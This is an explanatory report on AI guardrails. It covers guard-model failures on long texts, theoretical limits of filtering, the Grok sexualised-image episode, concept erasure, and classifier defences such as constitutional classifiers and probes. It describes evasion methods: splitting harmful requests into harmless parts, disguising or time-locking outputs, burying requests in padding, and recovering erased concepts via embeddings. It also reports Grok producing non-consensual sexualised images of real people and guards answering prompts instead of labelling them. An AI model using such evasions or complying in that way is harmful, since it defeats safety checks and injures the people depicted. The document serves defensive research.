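Two of the guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%, and some of the answers contained the kind of material a guard should block. If the deployer never displays the guard's output and blocks any prompt left unlabelled, the fault blocks some harmless requests but releases nothing harmful.

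### Long texts dilute the evidence

Many guard models are trained mostly on short texts, but users now submit whole documents and generative models write thousands of words of reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and loose modes. They placed harmful and harmless samples inside Wikipedia text that a group of the same guards had rated safe, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words.

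Between the shortest and longest texts, recall on harmful samples fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points, while the share of harmless samples judged correctly fell by only 1.3 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B held up best, falling from 83.7% to 68.9%. WildGuard fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, though nearly 40% of its outputs at the greatest length contained no readable verdict and counted as errors. When the padding was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text, average recall in six guards still fell by 33 to 41 points.

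To test whether length itself was the problem, the researchers also filled the whole text with copies of the same harmful sample. Recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when the padding was harmless. Most of the loss therefore comes from the shrinking share of harmful material.

The likely mechanism involves attention, the process by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. For each token, the model assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. Chen and colleagues examined the weights at the last input token, just before the verdict, in six guards. From the shortest to the longest texts, the weight on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the padding took up more of the total. The difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores also shrank, in several guards by enough to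 change verdicts to "safe".

The top 5% of attention heads, the units that compute these weights, accounted for between 28% and 52% of the attention to the harmful passage. When the researchers multiplied the selected heads' attention to that passage by eight, average recall rose by 6.4 points, while doing the same with random heads had almost no effect. Diluted attention seems to cause some of the failures, but the modest gain suggests that these heads are only part of the explanation.

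Chen and colleagues tried two repairs that need no retraining. One splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece, and blocks the whole text if any piece is flagged. The other sharpens the selected heads, concentrating their attention on fewer tokens. For both repairs, software chooses the settings based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. The table gives averages for six guards. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall, and 100 is a perfect score.

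| Test | Measure | Original | Splitting | Sharpening |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Samples inside Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Jailbreaks with many harmful examples | Recall | 73.6% | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| Harmful requests in long harmless text | Recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long answers, first collection | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long answers, second collection | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

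The weaker guards benefited most. Splitting improved Qwen3Guard's average by only 1.75 points and left PolyGuard's almost unchanged. It also requires more computation than sharpening.

The two tests that report only recall contained no harmless texts, so they don't measure false alarms, and a guard that blocked everything would also score 100%. Splitting a long harmless document gives the filter many chances to flag it by mistake. A text of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If each piece had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, the filter would block about 27% of harmless documents of that length. Splitting also does little to catch harm that appears only when distant parts of a text are read together.

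### Rare harm and repeated attempts

Even a very accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. For example, a filter with 99% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would do so on a service that handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9,900 | 499,950 | 509,850 |
| Passed | 100 | 99,490,050 | 99,490,150 |
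| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter misses 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 499,950 harmless ones. Its precision is 9,900 / 509,850, or about 2%. If the company sent every flag to human reviewers, they would have to read about half a million exchanges. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% without losing any recall would raise precision to about 17%, but about five out of six flags would still be wrong, so a company that banned every flagged user would still mostly ban innocent people.

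Precision on a published test is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live service unless harmful content is equally common in both. It can also vary widely between test sets. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that one guard had 91.6% precision on test data from the same collection as its training data, but 56.5% on real user conversations. Its recall was similar on both, at about 86% and 88%.

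Repeated attempts are a problem in the other direction, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try has probability p of getting through, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same blocked prompt again will often produce the same verdict, so repetition may succeed less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often. The company may also close the attacker's account well before the hundredth attempt, for example after ten.

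### Rare behaviour that a prompt can bring back

Several mathematical results set limits on what any guardrail can guarantee. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied trained models without separate filters. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

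Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training may make α tiny, but a prompt changes the weights. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad part against the good part are:

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad part than of the good part raises these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two parts stay distinct, so that each further sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds by about e^β or more. They also assume that the bad part behaves badly after any prompt. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of this many sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part:

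(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The small number ε sets how close the model must come to the bad part's behaviour. Suppose α is about two in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.05. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds less than one sentence. These values of α and β are within the ranges the researchers estimated for Meta's Llama models. In their experiments with Llama 2 13B chat, a few sentences were enough to shift the model's behaviour, and an instruction to behave well delayed the shift by about one sentence.

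The theorem applies only if training leaves some of the behaviour in place and the two parts are distinct. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so the experiments used a model fine-tuned to stand in for it. The theorem does not address whether a separate filter would catch the prompt, and it covers only the next sentence the model writes, not a long set of usable instructions.

### Harmful results from harmless parts

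Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a user can divide a forbidden result into individually harmless parts, request them in separate conversations, and combine them afterwards. The filter may classify every part correctly and still fail to prevent the result, because it has no access to the plan that connects them. Blocking every part that could belong to something harmful would also block much ordinary work.

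The argument assumes that the user knows which parts to request and how to combine them. A model that outputs single letters gives the user everything needed to spell out a dangerous text, but no new knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk depends on the case, and they did not measure how often such attacks succeed. They also model a filter that checks one text at a time. Monitoring an account across conversations might reveal the pattern, unless the user spreads the requests over several accounts or services.

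Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate result about disguised outputs. Suppose a model can transform its answer in any reversible way the user asks, and the filter receives only the transformed answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that had to stop every disguised harmful text would have to block everything. This holds even for outputs of limited length. But it requires a model that applies such transformations reliably, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result on outputs does not cover a filter that checks the prompt as well as the answer, or one that uses the model's internal activity, as OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 do.

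### Harm that takes too long to detect

A filter may also have all the necessary information and too little time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their main theorem on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for this number:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Whoever chose the primes can use a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to perform t squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

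In the proof, a user encrypts a harmful request so that solving a time-lock puzzle unlocks it, and hides the result in text that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and then carries out the request. A filter that runs for much less time cannot solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the text from an innocent prompt. The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide such a message, and that the filter runs for significantly less time than the model.

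The attack also needs a model built to find and solve the hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues prove that such models can exist, but not that any chatbot on the market works this way. They acknowledge that their example may look contrived, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed far-fetched. This is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it does not support their broader conclusion that external filters cannot make a model safe, because a filter can still stop most of the attacks that people try.

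A related theorem covers output filters, including filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognise from the prompt and the answer. A complicated business plan whose damage appears only years later might be an example. The theorem has little bearing on harm that is easy to recognise, such as an explicit threat. Ball and colleagues note that output filters for such harm are trivial to construct.

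### When a perfect filter could exist

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives an exact condition for a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce every possible finite text, such a filter exists only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and correctly answers whether a given text breaks the rule. A ban on listed phrases is decidable because a program can search for them.

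No filter can perfectly enforce a ban on every program that would ever do something harmful. A program could run an arbitrary calculation and do the harmful thing only if the calculation ends. To classify that program, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Under such a ban, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

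The result does not establish how often a filter will be wrong in practice. Real models produce texts of limited length, so the number of possible texts is finite, and a perfect filter could in principle be an enormous list marking each one as permitted or forbidden. Nobody has a general method for compiling that list. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate. A filter that makes infinitely many errors can therefore make almost none in ordinary use.

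A low average error rate does not protect a filter against attackers, who choose texts to get past it. Suppose attackers account for a fraction *a* of all uses, each of these uses succeeds with probability *s*, and each success causes a loss of at least *L*. The expected loss per use is then at least *a* × *s* × *L*, no matter how rarely the filter fails for everyone else.

All these theorems also assume an exact definition of what is forbidden. Real rules are often less precise, and some depend on facts outside the text. For example, a filter cannot determine whether an accusation against a named person is true from the accusation alone. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule defined by meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary, instead of requiring that a system never break it. To show that it meets such a rate against attackers,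 a company would need to test with adaptive attacks as well as ordinary traffic.

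## Why are image generators hard to guard?

A rule against making sexual images of people without their consent is hard to enforce because the picture doesn't show whether they consented, just as the text of an accusation doesn't show whether it is true. Developers can guard an image generator by cleaning its training data, filtering prompts, altering the trained model or checking the finished picture. None of these measures can establish consent, and each has other weaknesses. Many of these weaknesses showed when Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised pictures of women and children on a huge scale in December 2025 and January 2026.

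### Removing pictures from the training data

A generator that has never trained on sexual pictures will usually draw them badly. But generators can combine things they learned separately, so deleting every image of child abuse from the training data may not be enough if the model can still draw naked adults and clothed children. Tennessee teenagers suing xAI, Grok's developer, argue in a complaint quoted in Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) that a model able to sexualise adults "cannot be prevented" from doing the same to minors. That is plausible if the developer relies only on removing data, but overstated for a whole system, because a later filter can still block the picture.

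Removing all nudity from the training data would be safer, but it would leave swimwear and underwear, which feature in many of the Grok pictures. People who download an open-weight model can also put back what the developer removed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that people can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse. Some developers may never have removed the material. The law firm Lieff Cabraser alleges on behalf of its clients that Stability AI trained open-weight models on abuse images, and that other companies built nudification apps on those models.

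### Filtering the prompt

A prompt filter works best when the wording of a request reveals its purpose. Photo-editing prompts often don't reveal it, because the uploaded picture supplies much of the meaning.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from February and March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which it had generated an image. In 1,526 of them, Grok had supplied a sexualised picture of a real person at a user's request. Making clothes more revealing (60.4% of these conversations) and adding a sexualised outfit (54.1%) were more common than removing clothes or increasing nudity (42.2%), and 20.2% involved a new pose or camera angle. Three quarters combined at least two kinds of change. A language model assigned these categories, so the percentages are approximate. For costume changes, users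 typically attached a second picture showing the outfit, so the words alone revealed little.

Changing a person's clothes or pose is harmless in many photographs, and an image editor that refused every such change would be of little use. A filter therefore has to consider any earlier edits as well as the current request.

Users also adapt their wording. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the companies said that "adversarial users" got around Grok's safeguards with seemingly innocuous words. A list of banned words is a poor defence because users can give an ordinary word a new meaning faster than a company can update the list.

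### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, such as nudity or a cartoon character. In a typical method for diffusion models, the developer trains the model further until a prompt naming the concept leads to roughly the same noise estimate as a neutral prompt, which steers the picture away from the concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds pictures to this process. The original model first generates example pictures of the concept, and each training step then uses one of them along with the prompt to guide the removal.

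Researchers measure both what an erasure method removes and what it damages. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures removal with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches a text. A lower score for the erased concept means stronger erasure. The paper measures damage to concepts the model should keep with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical measure of the difference between two sets of pictures. A lower distance means less damage. One test erases characters such as Snoopy and then checks the model's pictures of Pikachu and of dogs.

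A method can do well on simple tests like this and still fail when a prompt doesn't name the erased concept. *EMMA* (2025) tested five methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, sexual content and copyrighted material. The methods worked poorly when prompts described the erased concept indirectly, and they damaged harmless concepts that looked similar to it. Some also worsened the model's gender and ethnic bias. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that erasing "vehicle" should also erase cars and red cars, which the usual tests don't check.

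Erased concepts can also return through inputs other than text. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that existing erasure methods worked well against text prompts but largely failed against learned embeddings (numerical codes that stand in for a concept without naming it) and inverted latents (noisy starting points computed from an existing picture). With these inputs, the erased concept came back more than 90% of the time. Erasure seems to weaken the link between a word and a picture but leave much of the model's ability to draw the picture.

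The 90% figure comes from a white-box setting, where the attacker can access the model's parameters, so it applies mostly to open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can refuse to accept such codes, but it has to accept pictures if it offers photo editing. *M-ErasureBench* lists editing among the uses that earlier work on erasure overlooked.

Even perfect erasure would do little to prevent many of the Grok pictures, because developers might erase nudity, but few would erase swimwear. Erasing a celebrity's name also doesn't help when the user uploads the celebrity's photograph.

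### Checking the finished picture

An output classifier can recognise nudity no matter how the user phrased the request. But it cannot determine from the pixels whether the person is real or agreed to the picture, and it can only estimate the person's age.

Fontana and colleagues' work shows how difficult the judgement is, even with more information than most output filters have. They gave a large open-weight model the text of each conversation and the pictures before and after editing. It flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them (58%). If X had used this model as an automatic filter, it would have wrongly blocked 1,117 pictures, about 2.3% of all those outside the confirmed cases.

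The estimate of 1,526 cases is probably too low, although the single reviewer may have confirmed some cases wrongly. The model's recall was about 98% in a check of 200 conversations, but half of those were flagged, whereas about 95% of the full collection was unflagged. If the model missed one case in every hundred unflagged conversations, it missed about 470 cases, and the true total would be nearer 2,000.

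People disagreed about these pictures too. Three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, and their agreement on whether Grok had complied was 0.736, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and the edit showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate.

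The researchers had to judge consent from users' wording. In 57 of the 1,526 conversations, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else. Neither wording proves whether the person consented, because a user can falsely claim to be the person in the photograph, and a friend may have agreed to the edit.

### Why a photograph of a real person is harder than an invented figure

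A company can write rules for pictures of invented figures based on content alone, such as no nudity, or no sexual content involving anyone who looks under 18. But whether a picture of a real person is acceptable or abusive may also depend on who that person is and whether they agreed to it.

In January 2026, Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in a post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). To follow that rule, a system has to determine whether an uploaded face belongs to a real person, but generated faces can look just like photographs.

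Face matching could protect some celebrities, but it can't protect people who aren't on the list of faces it checks against. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people targeted in Fontana and colleagues' data. That figure is rough, because the model that assigned people's public roles was right only 52% of the time.

An uploaded photograph also makes some earlier guardrails irrelevant. The upload supplies the face, so the person doesn't have to be in the training data and the model doesn't have to recognise their name.

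A company can avoid much of the consent problem with a blunter rule against ever making a photographed person's clothes more revealing. This would block some legitimate requests, such as those from people editing their own holiday pictures or shops showing swimwear on a paid model. Only 57 of the 1,526 conversations (3.7%) seemed to come from the person in the picture, so the rule would have wrongly blocked few of those conversations. It would also block some harmless edits outside that group, but the data do not show how many.

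### What Grok allowed in December 2025

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, users could reach Grok's image tools by tagging the @Grok account in a thread on X, using the Grok feature inside X, or going to the separate Grok app and website. Pictures from the @Grok account were public by default. Pictures made the other two ways were private unless the user shared a link.

The @Grok account had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving faces. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video followed in August. On 23 and 24 December, the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other users. The button took users to the Grok website, where they could edit the picture and download it or post it on X. The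 companies told the Commissioner that they had no process for getting consent from the people shown, and that users were primarily responsible for what they generated.

Requests for edits surged after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, the New York Times, and two nonprofits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and AI Forensics, estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

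| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images appearing to show children | 0.5% | 23,338 |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |

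CCDH drew a random sample from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled these counts up to the full total. Because the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images depends much more on how "sexualised" is defined than on sampling error.

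That definition was broad, covering realistic pictures of people in sexual positions as well as people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate combines edited photographs of real people with images of people Grok invented. The 3 million is therefore not a count of non-consensual images, though Grok clearly edited a very large number of photographs of real people.

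AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of its sample showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share, but the two figures are compatible because AI Forensics counted everyone who looked that young, while CCDH counted only sexualised images of children.

Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct URL.

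### What the restrictions covered

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. DW reports that X also began blocking some image generation by location. The ban on edits did not cover the Grok app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

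The number of such images on X did fall. According to the Privacy Commissioner, AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of its sample from late December, but in about 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that drop came before the second restriction could have had much effect, so the payment requirement or fading interest probably explains it. After the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

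The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In late January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The reporters did not ask for full nudity. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

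The @Grok account also still produced some sexualised pictures of real people after both restrictions. In Fontana and colleagues' data, all from after that point, about 3% of the image conversations ended in one. This cannot be compared directly with CCDH's 65%, which included invented people and ordinary swimwear. The 1,526 cases in Fontana and colleagues' data came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for 20.3%. Closing a few accounts early could have prevented a substantial share of the cases without any improvement in the image classifiers.

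### Weak guardrails and missing ones

xAI has mostly presented the episode as a case of users defeating its safeguards. Musk blamed "adversarial hacking", NPR reports, and in a lawsuit against one user the company called Grok a "neutral tool" that he had misused through misleading prompts. This may be true of some cases. The restriction on the @Grok account was a real guardrail, and the pictures that Fontana and colleagues found show that it was weak.

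Technical difficulty doesn't explain the Reuters results. A classifier cannot tell from an image whether someone consented, but the reporters used no disguised wording and often stated outright that the person had not. Three competitors refused the same requests, so a suitable guardrail was clearly feasible. In January, Grok's app and website either lacked one or had one so weak that it made little difference. By the companies' own account, there was no consent process. xAI did have a policy against sexualising children, but a written policy does not itself block images, and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) says some of the images apparently violated it.

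People suing xAI make stronger claims about its design, but these remain allegations. One complaint alleges that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards that would have prevented the images, according to Tech Policy Press. Another cites instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" from its users, FindLaw reports. In a third case, a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images (Michigan Public, 2026). If so, monitoring of his account either did not exist or failed for a long time. Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November 2026, allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards.

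The Canadian Commissioner's conclusion differs in that it followed an investigation in which both companies gave evidence. Global News reports that the Commissioner found the companies had launched the image tool without appropriate safeguards "at the outset". By June 2026 they had added several layers of protection, but had not shown the Commissioner that these were effective.

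## How can models and their filters be made more robust?

Developers and researchers have published several methods for making guardrails harder to defeat, along with test results. Most of this work concerns text, and much of it is about preventing models from helping with weapons or hacking, where a single guardrail failure could do great harm.

### Reasoning about written rules

Ordinary refusal training doesn't give a model the developer's safety rules. The developer uses the rules to label example answers, and the model has to infer from the labels which requests to refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks and needless refusals partly to this indirect training and partly to models having to answer without time to work through borderline requests.

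Deliberative alignment is a training method for reasoning models, which write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful and puts the relevant safety rules into its system prompt. The model applies the rules to a request in its chain of thought and then answers. Another model, also given the rules, filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the rules without being given them. In a final stage, the model answers more requests, and a reward model with access to the rules scores the results. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand.

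OpenAI compared o1, a model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 was better both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that look alarming, so it reduced both kinds of error instead of trading one for the other. Because the model reasons before it answers, its decision to refuse also depends less on the first words of the answer. Qi and colleagues tried to fix that same weakness by training models to recover from a harmful opening. The drawbacks are that the model must write extra text before answering and must be trained again whenever the rules change.

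OpenAI used the same method for o3, but o3's decisions still depended heavily on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a technical question about fireworks that asked for the same information. The model fully answered the version that looked like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. It was still judging the user's purpose, which a user can hide.

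### Giving the safe part of an answer

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, changed what the training rewards. A model trained for safe completions can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest an alternative. The reward for each answer is:

reward = h × s

Here h is a score for helpfulness and s is a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1.0. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation.

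OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illegal activity so that they depend on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the prompt sought advice on wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways too. In the experimental models, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and made little difference on other prompts. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage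 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but its other improvements probably explain some of that difference.

A reasoning model graded those answers. People then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's rules.

| Human judgement | Experimental, refusals | Experimental, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
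| More helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The gain in helpfulness was largest on malicious prompts, at over one point on a four-point scale, but a flat refusal gets the lowest score on that scale by definition. Much of the gain there probably reflects refusals that now come with an explanation or an alternative.

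Multiplying the two scores also lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness. An answer with a minor violation that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get a higher combined score than the general explanation above. This may be why the experimental safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly mild. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so little can be concluded from these results about adaptive attacks. Scoring each answer separately also doesn't stop a user from collecting the parts of a harmful answer one at a time, each harmless on its own, as Glukhov and colleagues described.

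Some researchers prefer to keep a strict distinction between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps it and changes only the refusals, adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Training filters from a written constitution

Even a well-trained model will sometimes give a harmful answer, so developers have also worked on the filters around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic designed to block universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on nearly every harmful question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them, which a universal jailbreak would provide. Without one, an attacker who had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten.

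The "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of household chemicals and restricts help with acquiring controlled ones. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then creates variations by translating, paraphrasing and adding known types of jailbreak, and another model invents further attacks. The training data also includes a large pool of harmless text to limit over-refusal. This process gives the classifiers a much wider range of examples than a published test collection would, and Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new data.

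One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Stopping is final, so a brief false alarm does as much damage as a lasting one. Training accounts for this by gradually replacing the current score with the highest score so far:

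p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

Here s(t) is the classifier's score after t tokens, and p(t) is the probability compared with the correct label during training. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start, the classifier learns from every position, which keeps training stable. Later, it learns to raise its score only when it is confident.

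Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. In an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), they submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, but nine reached that level on more than six. Some of the best attempts exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include points from the grading rubric.

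In one reported attack that seemed to succeed completely, the classifier had flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have offered it to the public. A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model with these classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, and nobody had attacked the later version in the same way.

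### Checking the whole exchange at lower cost

Attackers later found ways around this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request across harmless material, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss the harm. The disguises also made the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce capability less.

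Anthropic tried an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing. This was more robust but used 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. The next version saved computing by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its flags only trigger a second check and don't block the exchange.

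The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations the guarded model already computes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Aziz and colleagues and Cao and colleagues had found that activations often contain information about harm even when the model fails to refuse, and a probe lets the system act on that information. A probe also takes little compute. For one model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

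Training a probe is complicated by the fact that the labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may begin with perfectly ordinary sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust those sentences too. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm, and give the most weight in training to positions where the average is highest. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

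final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe and a classifier together worked better than two classifiers, apparently because their errors overlapped less.

Human testers attacked each version with eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

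| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
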